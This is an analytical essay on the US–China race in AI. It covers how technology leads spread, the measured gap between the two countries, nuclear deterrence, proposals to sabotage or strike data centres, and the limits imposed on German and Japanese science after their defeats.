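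A rival can also steal technology it cannot develop itself. Arbel and Tokson regard AI models as easier to steal than nuclear secrets, because private companies store them in networked data centres. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, points to a 2023 breach at OpenAI that exposed internal details of its technology. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and in 2022 about 47% of the world's top AI researchers had earned their first degree in China.

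Catching up gets cheaper over time. Training a model as good as GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later, according to Abiri. The cost of running models fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Some developers also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. By Epoch AI's measure, the best of these trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. A state with no frontier developer of its own could therefore use AI only a few months behind the best closed models, as long as developers kept publishing open-weight ones.

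All this is strong evidence that a leader's technology spreads to its rivals, but much weaker evidence that the other gaps would close. The leader also benefits when costs fall, and because it has more chips, it can do more with each improvement in efficiency. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, because they depend on factories, huge investment and know-how that is hard to write down. Sytsma's hardware moat depends on the same things. DeepSeek showed that a follower could match a leading model, but it did not show that a follower could match the data centres behind one.

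Abiri doubts that export controls can preserve a hardware lead. One study of 30 semiconductor companies found that those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But a company can do much more of both and still produce worse chips.

The two sides disagree most about self-improvement. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, as with most technologies, so the follower would close the gap once its own AI began to improve itself. In Sytsma's terms, they think *a* is positive, while believers in an intelligence explosion think it is negative. No country has gone through an intelligence explosion, so a trailing government would have to bet on one view or the other.

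### Races with and without a finish line

Whether a lead can be permanent also depends on the kind of race. In *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch distinguish definite races from indefinite ones. A definite race has a finish line and an irreversible result, and it does not matter who was ahead along the way. A marathon is one example. They suggest that colonising the Moon is another, since an existing settlement would be hard to dislodge. An indefinite race has no finish line. Each side's position matters throughout, but a loser can recover. Prasad and Welch put AI in this group, along with the race between Britain and Germany to build battleships before 1914.

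Arbel and Tokson agree that the AI race has no finish line. They think a state could win a lasting military victory only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or frightening it into permanent submission. Of the possibilities raised in the debate, an intelligence explosion would come closest to a finish line, because rivals might never catch up with the first state to start one.

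Whether the race has a finish line affects what a trailing state might concede. In a definite race, only the finish counts, so being behind is no reason to stop, and afterwards there is nothing left to concede. A state that believes in a finish line should therefore race hardest near the end. In an indefinite race, it can follow at a distance and speed up later, so it loses relatively little by making the mildest form of concession. Dismantling its AI industry or accepting limits subject to inspection would be harder to reverse, and a state that expects to recover has little reason to do either.

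Prasad and Welch take a more hawkish view, arguing that the United States must stay ahead at all times because a China that had briefly caught up might attack Taiwan before the chance passed. They call this pressure to act while there is still time "temporal claustrophobia", a phrase from the historian Nick Mulder. The same pressure can drive a trailing state to preventive war.

### The measured gap between the United States and China

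By Epoch AI's measure, every model at the frontier from 2023 to December 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In spring 2026, CAISI estimated the gap at about eight months. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, were four to seven months behind, according to The Decoder. That gap had been six to ten months at the start of 2025. The institute's analysis predates its tests of Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026.

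Test scores make the gap look smaller. Business Today (2026) reports that the best American model led by 2.7% in March 2026, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which said the gap "has effectively closed". *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year.

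These percentages are hard to interpret. The four-month lag that Epoch AI reports for open-weight models equals eight points on its index, where GPT-5 scores 150. Eight points is only about 5% of GPT-5's score, but it is also about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A lag in months is easier to understand, but it can also mislead. If progress speeds up, a follower that stays seven months behind falls further behind in what its models can do.

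The gap also depends on the task. Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at building the visible parts of websites and apps, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had reset the race overnight. But it was far behind the best American models at exploiting software flaws, the ability that worries China's security ministry. CAISI warns that its estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability is less certain than its estimates for other models, because it rests on a single test of 41 tasks.

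Assessments of China's position changed again in the autumn. In September, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) still described Chinese developers as gaining ground through efficiency. On 27 November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that they could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology and a crackdown on distillation.

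The gap in resources is much wider. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power, measured by chip cluster performance, and China had 15%. Abiri cites another estimate from the same month that puts the American advantage at about ten to one. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), the 2026 AI Index counts $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. That comparison leaves out state funding.

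China has stayed within months of the frontier with a fraction of the compute. Beijing can reasonably take this as evidence that leads in AI do not last. Washington can reply that a lasting hardware advantage would look much the same in its early years, when models are still close and the leader is building far more data centres. The evidence does not settle which is right, and a government deciding whether to concede would probably choose the interpretation that lets it keep competing.

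### The timing problem

While the gap is small, the trailing state has a lot to bargain with, because it might catch up or at least force the leader to spend heavily to stay ahead. But it also sees no reason to yield. Once the gap is hopeless, it may be ready to yield, but its promise to stop competing is worth very little to a leader that spends ten times the trailing state's entire output on hardware.

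The best time for a deal is when both sides expect the gap to widen and the trailing government can still do something about it. That government would have to act on a forecast while its own models still looked competitive. Sytsma recommends watching the feedbacks, such as how fast AI use is growing, how much income goes into new hardware and how much models improve with use. These are harder for a rival to observe than test scores, but a government that waits for proof will probably wait too long. The outlook can also change before a negotiation ends, and an official in Beijing who had argued for concession in the spring of 2026 would have looked foolish by July.

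The leader, too, has a reason to wait. If it expects to pull away, it can offer less for the same concession next year, or do without the concession. If it doubts that it will, it should offer good terms early, but doing so would give the follower reason to think the race is still open.

Sytsma's model covers income but not military power. A trailing state with nuclear weapons would keep some leverage however poor it became relative to the leader.

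## Nuclear deterrence, sabotage and preventive attack in an AI race

Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI would give its owner little power to coerce a nuclear-armed rival. His example is North Korea, which has less than half as many people as South Korea, 7% as many as the United States, and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, a determined great power could have overrun such a country unless another great power protected it. Now North Korea's nuclear forces make an invasion too dangerous, and the United States, with thousands more warheads, has not been able to make Kim Jong Un stop building nuclear weapons.

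### Could superintelligence defeat a nuclear deterrent?

A nuclear deterrent works if a country that suffers a surprise attack would still have enough weapons to destroy the attacker's cities. Strategists call this a secure second strike. Advocates of racing often assume that superintelligence would let a state eliminate its rivals' second strike. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects states that have superintelligence to "wield complete dominance over those who don't." The table lists the main ways a state might lose its second strike and the countermeasures that Fearon thinks would defeat them.

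| What the leader's AI would have to do | What the trailing state could do about it |
|---|---|
| Find submarines, mobile launchers and bombers so that the leader can destroy them all at once | Add decoys and hidden reserves, or move submarines into protected waters such as large lakes |
| Run a missile defence with no gaps | Use decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver weapons by other means |
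| Disable the systems that carry launch orders | Cut those systems off from outside networks and rely on codes printed on paper |

Russia has already responded in this way to a weaker threat. Its worries about American missile defences appear to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that such defences could not stop.

Fearon's main objection to a disarming strike is that it would have to work the first time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them against the real target. As an invented example, suppose the trailing state has 100 weapons and the leader has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the leader has only a 37% chance of destroying all 100. Raising the chance to 99.9% per weapon brings this to about 90%.

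This arithmetic would not apply to an attack on command systems, because a single success could prevent the rival from launching any of its weapons. That makes it the most worrying item in the table. But the effect would probably be temporary, so the leader would have to destroy the rival's weapons or overthrow its government before it recovered.

People who expect more from superintelligence can always imagine a way around each countermeasure. For example, if the launch systems are isolated, perhaps the AI could brainwash the people who run them. Fearon compares this way of arguing to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He admits he has no answer to an AI that can control minds, but says nobody should want to race to build one, since nobody could trust even their own government with it.

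Rendall and colleagues are less willing to set limits on what superintelligence could do. They suggest that people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning. Under that uncertainty, the leader has reason not to attack, since it would first have to be nearly certain of success, but the trailing state still has reason to be afraid, since it would have to be nearly certain of its own safety before it relaxed.

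Each side of this debate makes an assumption about speed. The leader can disarm its rival only if its AI produces working hardware before the rival adapts. Fearon thinks this unlikely, because even a brilliant design needs factories, trained crews and thousands of small decisions before it becomes a usable weapon. But his own argument requires the trailing state to notice the danger, pay for countermeasures and install them in time. He accepts that the speed of its response would depend on its politics and organisation. A rapid intelligence explosion would therefore be the hardest case for his argument, even if every countermeasure in the table would eventually work.

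Some countermeasures are dangerous in themselves. Rendall and colleagues note that the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the decision to launch, and that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They also warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

### What a deterrent protects

According to Fearon, nuclear weapons turned conflict between great powers from a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome, into an auction. Each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side that cares more can outbid a stronger one.

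A trailing state would run a very high risk of war to avoid surrendering political control. It would probably also run more risk than a leader that threatened war to get inspectors into its data centres, since those data centres are on its own soil. Its nuclear weapons would help it much less in other disputes. They do not force anyone to sell it chips, and Fearon accepts that AI could help an army seize territory that matters less to the other side. He adds that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A leader might therefore be able to put pressure on a nuclear-armed rival in many ways, but it probably could not use military threats to make that rival abandon AI.

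A secure deterrent also changes the earlier invented example, in which a state that conceded without a guarantee could lose everything. Suppose the trailing state's nuclear weapons ensure that it keeps 0.3 later, whatever the leader has promised. Conceding is then worth 0.70, the same as with a credible guarantee. But the weapons protect the state equally well if it races and loses. Racing on is now worth 0.4 today, plus 0.34 later (a 20% chance of 0.5 and an 80% chance of 0.3), minus the 0.05 it gives up by racing, which comes to 0.69.

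Fighting is still worth only 0.50, and far less if the war is nuclear. The deterrent therefore removes the reason to attack but leaves conceding and racing worth almost the same, so a little national pride would be enough to keep the state in the race.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A trailing state that refuses to yield might also try to stop the leader. Great powers already have the means to do this, according to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War.

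In Delaney's restatement of the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, great powers will see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as a threat to their security and survival, so they will use force to prevent it. They might begin with cyberattacks and could go as far as strikes on data centres or power supplies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think AI projects are relatively easy to disrupt. A government that understands this should expect a bid for dominance to fail, and so should not make one.

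If MAIM works, the trailing state does not have to concede, because the leader holds back instead. Both states could keep developing AI as long as neither tried to use it to become invulnerable to the other. MAIM is therefore a direct alternative to plans that rely on the trailing state conceding.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, the trailing state has to act before it has been harmed, based on what it thinks is happening inside a data centre. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

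The same essay argues that there is no obvious point at which to attack. AI improves in many small steps, and a government that has tolerated the earlier ones will struggle to explain why the next is worth a war. It could announce a red line in advance, but the leading state might cross it without either side knowing. In her chapter of a joint publication with colleagues, Kreps thinks this ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself, because states would be guessing at each other's abilities and intentions.

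Even a well-timed attack might not achieve much. *Promoting Stability* points out that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In another chapter of the same collection, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller recommends that developers prepare for an attack by spreading out their facilities, including among allies, and keeping the capacity to rebuild.

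The leader's ability to recover from sabotage matters less when its lead is small. With the United States seven or eight months ahead, an attack that delayed American developers by eight months could erase the lead even if they rebuilt everything. If the leader were several years ahead, the trailing state would have to attack repeatedly, against developers who were now on guard. Sabotage is therefore most useful when the gap is small, but that is also when the trailing state has the least reason to risk it.

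Small, covert attacks are easier to imagine than the open confrontation MAIM describes. Mueller notes that good defences do little to deter an attacker that loses almost nothing by trying, because it can try again. Threats of punishment also do little if the victim cannot tell who was responsible. But a saboteur that hides its involvement gives up the open threat that deterrence depends on. A trailing state could slow the leader this way for years without persuading it to accept any limit.

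Critics of MAIM have proposed different ways to keep the peace. *Promoting Stability* favours mutual restraint. Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, propose a strategy called "AGI Rideout", in which the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. A trailing state would gain less from sabotaging a more resilient industry. That might make it more willing to negotiate, but a frightened government could also decide that it had to act before the defences were ready.

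### Who would attack first?

The leading state could also launch a preventive attack. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the factors that would push a state towards such an attack and applies them to the development of AGI. The later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and finds that war is unlikely overall, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

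This is plausible. A state that wants to prevent a monopoly has to risk war on the basis of a forecast, against an opponent that may already be stronger. A state that has AGI knows what the technology can do, and may believe that it can protect itself from the consequences of attacking. Racing on could therefore become more dangerous for the trailing state after the leader succeeds. Fear of attack would then give the trailing state a new reason to concede, but the leader may not be willing to attack a nuclear-armed state.

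*The Manhattan Trap* gives more weight to the danger from the trailing state. It takes the case for racing on its own terms, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. But if that is true, the rival has good reason to attack before the leader finishes. The leader can avoid this only if one of three conditions holds:

- The rival does not understand what superintelligence would do. The leader would then have no need to race against it.
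- The leader can hide its progress. This is unlikely for a project that consumes so much electricity and so many chips.
- The rival thinks it has a good chance of winning. The race would then have to be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

Espionage poses a similar dilemma for the leader. If the rival can steal the technology, the lead will not last long, and if the rival cannot, it has more reason to attack. *The Manhattan Trap* also cites a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. A war game is weak evidence of how real governments would behave, since its players risk nothing, but it does show that people playing a losing state often choose not to yield.

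The list omits a fourth condition, that the rival expects to be safe after losing. It might trust the leader's promises or its own nuclear weapons. The paper excludes the second possibility by assuming that superintelligence would defeat a nuclear deterrent. If Fearon is right that it would not, the rival has much less reason to attack, but the leader also has much less reason to race. An American official who claims both that superintelligence would bring total dominance and that China would calmly accept this needs to explain why China would not believe the first claim.

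Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would act on this logic. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and strikes on data centres would mean war between nuclear powers over activity that looks harmless. Most of these obstacles would also restrain a government that was certain it was losing.

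However, the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. A state might run a similar risk to deny its rival a decisive advantage in AI, especially during a visible intelligence explosion. War might also start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A crisis there could begin over the island's status, and the AI race could make both sides less willing to back down.

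These forecasts depend heavily on what leaders believe. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, says in his newsletter *Import AI 430* that the RAND study presents AI policy experts with a dilemma, because convincing governments that AI will transform the balance of power may make war more likely, but saying nothing will leave governments unprepared. Keeping officials uninformed is unlikely to work for long, since AI companies advertise the power of their products to everyone.

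### Data centres as targets in 2026

In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attacks showed that a state would treat commercial data centres as military targets. They are weaker evidence about preventive attack, because the war was already under way, Iran was not trying to win an AI race, and the targets were in the Gulf rather than on American soil. They are consistent with Mueller's suggestion the year before that AI facilities could be attacked in a war fought over something else.

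The idea of attacking data centres to prevent AGI entered the Washington debate later in the year. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, considers what the United States should do if China seemed likely to reach AGI first. Stokes, a former national security staffer in the Obama administration, wants Washington to examine diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, including strikes before the system is finished.

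Some coverage made Stokes's argument sound like a call for war. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, describes a call to start preparing drills. The formal recommendations are milder and include running a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal China's technology. According to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

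The proposal is still revealing because it imagines the United States losing the race. Stokes considers theft, sabotage and bombing, but does not recommend accepting second place. This is one analyst's view rather than government policy, but it suggests that Americans who hope China would concede have little interest in conceding themselves.

Parts of the CNAS report weaken the case for an attack. It argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence. If so, preventing AGI hardly seems worth the risk of nuclear war. The report also warns that AGI might arrive gradually and out of sight, which would leave no clear moment to strike.

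William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called the idea of striking Chinese data centres over their possible future use "the height of recklessness". The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) used similar words in the headline of *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), which objects that the proposal uses a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. Chinese officials who take the proposal seriously might conclude that overtaking the United States would be as dangerous as falling behind. That could make them value second place a little more, but it also gives them a reason to hide and protect their data centres, which would make any later agreement harder to verify.

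### The beliefs behind each choice

Whether a trailing state attacks, tolerates the leader's AI or concedes depends largely on a few of its government's beliefs. Mueller likewise argues, about deterrence in general, that what leaders expect from AGI matters more than how close it really is. The table shows the most likely choice for each combination of beliefs.

| Will its deterrent survive? | Would an attack work and stay limited? | Would the leader keep its promises? | Most likely choice |
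|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Either | Tolerate the leader's AI and race on or follow |
| No | Yes | No | Attack or sabotage |
| No | No | No | Race harder and build more survivable weapons |
| No | No | Yes | Concede in return for a guarantee |
| No | Yes | Yes | Bargain, with an attack as the alternative |

Attack requires the most unusual set of beliefs. The government has to think that the leader's AI is powerful enough to defeat its nuclear weapons, that a limited attack could still stop the project, and that the leader wouldn't escalate in response. Governments have made mistakes of this kind before, and a covert cyberattack would make it easier to believe that the leader wouldn't escalate.

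A government that agrees with Fearon is most likely to choose tolerance. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first because it expects to be better at using the technology. It might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Attacking American developers would then destroy research that China hoped to copy. Letting the Americans go first would amount to following at a distance, the mildest form of concession.

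A government would go further than this and accept a formal cap or inspected limits only if it feared the leader's AI, saw no way to stop it and trusted the leader's word. A government that fears the leader rarely trusts it. One that saw no chance of catching up might concede without much trust, as in the invented example, but only if its deterrent or some other protection would let it survive losing the race.

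The leading state has some influence over these beliefs. If it boasts that its AI will make nuclear weapons obsolete, it encourages its rival to attack or race harder. Leaving the rival's deterrent alone makes conceding safer, but it also removes the threat that was supposed to make the rival concede.

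## Military defeat: Germany and Japan after 1945, and Germany after 1918

By the summer of 1945, Germany and Japan had no deterrent left and nothing to bargain with, so the winners could impose whatever limits they liked on their science and their armies. Both countries started at the last of the five steps of concession, the surrender of political control, and then moved back through the earlier ones. The most useful evidence comes from after the occupations, when both could have returned to advanced weapons but mostly did not. After losing the First World War in 1918, Germany signed a treaty with strict arms limits, but its army began evading them almost immediately.

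In 1945, Germany had a bigger technological lead to lose than Japan. It was ahead of everyone in ballistic missiles and had jet fighters in service. Neither country was close to an atomic bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum's history of the Japanese project, a general asked the physicist Yoshio Nishina why he needed 10 kilograms of uranium when he could use 10 kilograms of ordinary explosive.

### Taking German science

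The Allies were searching for German experts before the fighting stopped. *Physicists as reparations?* (Hagmann, 2023) describes two American aims. "Exploitation" meant using German researchers to catch up in fields where the United States was behind. "Denial" meant keeping them away from the Soviet Union, and it became the main aim as relations with Moscow worsened. Between May 1945 and December 1952, 642 foreign specialists entered the United States under Project Paperclip and related programmes. A secret American list from 1949 named Austrian scientists, including Erwin Schrödinger and Lise Meitner, whose return to Austria "should be forestalled at all costs".

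The Soviet Union took more people and gave them less choice. *Serving Two Dictators* (Mick, 2010) counts about 3,000 German experts who went there between 1945 and 1947. Soviet authorities put some 2,300 of them on trains, with their families, in one night in October 1946.

The Allies also took documents and patents. The historian Douglas O'Reagan calls this the largest attempt at technology transfer in history, covering everything from rockets to toys and watches. American teams alone screened about 3 billion pages. The value of what was taken was disputed. According to an AbeBooks description of a history of the programme, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accused the United States and Britain in 1947 of taking more than $10 billion in patents and know-how, which the American secretary of state angrily denied.

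All this did surprisingly little lasting damage to West Germany, which was an economic and scientific power again within a decade. O'Reagan argues that this is because science depends on skills and relationships that documents do not capture. To use German technology, the Allies had to work with Germans for long periods, which built business ties that helped both sides. In 1947 Werner Kliefoth, a nuclear physicist and mayor, warned that Germany could rebuild its dismantled factories but could not replace its lost scientists. He was too pessimistic, because the few thousand people it lost were a small part of its technical workforce, and some came home, including Georg Joos, a former head of research at the optics company Carl Zeiss.

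### A licensing system for research

The Allies also controlled what the scientists who stayed could work on. The Control Council's *Control of Scientific Research* (1946), usually called Law No. 25, applied in all four occupation zones. It sorted research as follows:

- Applied research on military subjects was illegal. So was applied research on a list of other subjects that included nuclear physics, aerodynamics, rockets, jet engines and shipbuilding.
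- Applied research on a second list of subjects needed written permission from the commander of the zone.
- Fundamental research was legal unless it was mainly military or needed installations so large or specialised that they would be valuable for military work.
- Any research that remained legal could take place only in an establishment that the zone commander had authorised.

The rule about installations made enforcement easier, because inspectors can find equipment such as a wind tunnel more easily than they can detect ideas. Zone commanders could inspect laboratories, which had to file regular reports. The Control Council also required research staff to register and removed senior scientists who had been active Nazis, although past weapons work alone was not grounds for dismissal. Breaking the law was punishable by prison or, in serious cases, death. The CIA's *Research Establishments*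 records a complete set of reports from laboratories in the American zone for 1946 to 1948.

The Allies gave up these powers slowly. When they allowed a West German government to take office in 1949, they kept control of disarmament and "related fields of scientific research", and of civil aviation, under the Occupation Statute (Federal Register, 1949). In March 1954 a British minister told parliament that the three Western powers still controlled atomic energy in West Germany (Hansard, 1954). That control ended with the occupation in May 1955, after ten years in which other countries had built reactors and jet airliners.

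### Japan's cyclotrons and aircraft

On 24 November 1945, American army engineers began dismantling Japan's four cyclotrons (research particle accelerators) in Tokyo, Kyoto and Osaka at the same time, apparently by mistake. *Accelerators and politics in postwar Japan* (Low, 2006) explains that Nishina, who worked at the RIKEN institute, had asked in October to use a cyclotron for biology, medicine, chemistry and metallurgy. The occupation authorities agreed, then referred the matter to Washington and withdrew permission. The office of General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, asked for someone to "secure" the machines, and officials apparently took this as an order to destroy them. RIKEN says that its two cyclotrons ended up in Tokyo Bay and that the American secretary of war admitted the mistake after US scientists protested.

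The people enforcing the ban did not understand what they were looking at. American personnel in Osaka mistook another piece of equipment for a fifth cyclotron. The embarrassed occupation authorities then brought in two American physicists, Harry Kelly and Gerald Fox, who could tell dangerous research from harmless. Kelly stayed for four years and spent much of that time helping Japanese science recover.

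The ban on atomic energy research remained in place even after investigators established that Japan had not built a bomb. The authorities registered physicists who knew about the subject and kept them under surveillance. In 1946 the Truman administration was ready to allow basic research and teaching in nuclear physics, but other members of the Far Eastern Commission, which set Allied policy for Japan, objected. The commission banned atomic research in 1947. Low found only one programme, Nishina's, that the authorities stopped. Other scientists avoided anything that might look like a violation, and many turned to theory, which needed no large machines.

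In late 1945 the occupation also banned Japanese people from building, owning or flying aircraft, and from researching or teaching aeronautics. Engineers moved to other industries. Tadanao Miki, who had designed a rocket-powered suicide aircraft for the navy, helped design the first Shinkansen, the high-speed train that entered service in 1964.

The bans on aviation and atomic research lapsed when Japan regained its independence in April 1952. On a visit in 1951, Ernest Lawrence, the American inventor of the cyclotron, had already persuaded the authorities to let Japan build one. Japanese physicists finished a small machine in 1952. A 63-inch cyclotron in Tokyo, slightly larger than the 60-inch machine RIKEN had lost, followed in 1957.

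### From imposed bans to chosen limits

Both countries went on to limit themselves, but it is hard to say exactly when the limits became voluntary. Some of the most important were conditions for regaining sovereignty, which the two governments accepted under occupation and therefore only partly by choice.

| | Imposed by the occupiers | Agreed in return for sovereignty | Chosen by an independent government |
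|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, later Germany | Research law of 1946; Allied control of atomic energy until 1955 | Renunciation of making atomic, biological and chemical weapons (1954); settlement of 1990 | Non-Proliferation Treaty (signed 1969, ratified 1975) |
| Japan | Destruction of the cyclotrons (1945); bans on atomic research and aviation until 1952 | Security treaty with the United States (1951) | Law limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses (1955); non-nuclear principles (1967); Non-Proliferation Treaty (signed 1970, ratified 1976) |

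The German renunciation of 1954 is the hardest to classify. That August, the French parliament rejected a plan for a European army, which would have let West Germany rearm under joint control. The Western powers wanted German soldiers to help defend against the Soviet Union, but France wanted protection from a rearmed Germany. In October Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons, and the following May West Germany joined NATO and the occupation ended. Hansard records the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, telling parliament that nobody had asked for the promise, which was "a voluntary act by the German Chancellor". It may have been voluntary, but Adenauer knew what France feared, and the occupiers already barred West Germany from making these weapons.

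The promise was also narrow. In the *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954), published by German History in Documents and Images, West Germany undertakes not to manufacture the weapons "in its territory" and accepts outside supervision, but it does not rule out making them elsewhere or acquiring them from an ally. In 1957 and 1958 West Germany discussed producing nuclear weapons jointly with France and Italy, until Charles de Gaulle came to power in France and ended the talks.

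A second list in the protocol covered long-range and guided missiles, large warships, most submarines and strategic bombers. West Germany could ask to change this list. A change required a recommendation from NATO's supreme commander and the agreement of two-thirds of the Council of the Western European Union, the alliance that administered the protocol. The council lifted these conventional limits in stages, finishing in the 1980s. The protocol offered no such procedure for atomic, biological or chemical weapons. This was sensible, because trust could grow over conventional arms without reopening the question of the most dangerous weapons.

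West Germany regained most of its sovereignty in 1955, but the United States, Britain and France kept their rights over Berlin and Germany as a whole, according to the treaty text published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1959). Those rights gave the Allies a say in reunification. In September 1990 the two German states and the four wartime Allies signed a settlement in Moscow. Germany reaffirmed that it would not make, possess or control nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which closed the gaps in the 1954 wording, and agreed to cap its armed forces at 370,000. In return, the four powers gave up their remaining rights, and the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its troops from eastern Germany by the end of 1994.

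Germany had strong reasons to accept in 1990, since it got reunification in exchange for renouncing a weapon it did not have. But by then West Germany had the largest economy in western Europe and had been under American protection for decades. The 1954 protocol ended in 2011, according to the entry for *Protocol No. III on the Control of Armaments* (1954) in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. The 1990 settlement and the Non-Proliferation Treaty still bind Germany.

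Japan's limits grew more out of domestic politics, although the occupiers had a large part in writing the 1947 constitution, which renounces war. In 1954 the Science Council, which represented Japanese scientists, demanded that all atomic research be open, democratic and independent. Parliament put these principles into law the following year and restricted atomic energy to peaceful purposes. In December 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Satō announced that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. Parliament endorsed these three non-nuclear principles in 1971.

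The third principle was less strict in practice. Low notes that the United States had kept nuclear weapons or their components at several places in Japan. In December 1964, two months after China's first nuclear test, Satō himself told the American ambassador that it was common sense for Japan to have nuclear weapons if others did. The next month, President Lyndon Johnson assured him that the United States would protect Japan. A secret study for Satō's government later in the decade concluded that Japan could build a small number of bombs but would be worse off politically if it did.

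### Why neither country built a bomb

American protection is the most obvious explanation. About 200,000 American troops stayed in Japan after the occupation, and the United States kept a large army in West Germany. These troops made the promise of protection easier to believe than a treaty alone would have, because American soldiers would have been among the first to die if the Soviet Union had attacked.

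But protection alone did not satisfy West Germany. Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* dates the country's pursuit of the bomb from 1954, the year of Adenauer's promise, to 1969. Gerzhoy argues that a protector may also have to threaten to abandon its ally before the ally will give up the pursuit. The more the ally needs the protector's guarantee, the better this threat works. This suggests that West Germany gave up the bomb partly because its protector left it little choice, which is less comforting than the usual story of two reformed countries.

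The Soviet threat gave West Germany a reason to want its own bomb but also made building one dangerous. Promises of protection mattered most in the years when a German nuclear force would have been large enough to alarm Moscow but too small to deter it. *Stuck Onshore* (2024) argues that West Germany's exposure to preventive attack helped keep American forces in Europe against Washington's wishes. President Eisenhower wanted to bring the troops home and leave the Europeans to defend themselves, but the allies resisted because they knew how risky the transition would be. Preventive war, or the fear of it, can therefore keep a weaker state from trying to catch up. In West Germany's case, it also helped make the American guarantee credible, because withdrawing would have been so dangerous.

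Access to markets and technology gave both countries another way to become powerful. West Germany joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade treaty, in 1951 and Japan joined in 1955, both with strong American support. By April 1956 Britain was also willing to consider West German requests for help with civil atomic energy, although one member of parliament worried that independent reactors would lead to a German bomb (Hansard 1956). A government that broke its word would have put its exports and reactor fuel at risk. This access probably made restraint easier to accept, but West Germany explored nuclear weapons while its exports were booming, so trade cannot have been enough to ensure restraint.

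The new institutions had more effect in Japan than in West Germany. Under the peace constitution and the law of 1955, a Japanese government that wanted a bomb would first have had to win an open political fight. West Germany's constitution banned preparations for a war of aggression, but its parliament still voted in 1958 to equip the army with missiles and aircraft that could carry American nuclear warheads.

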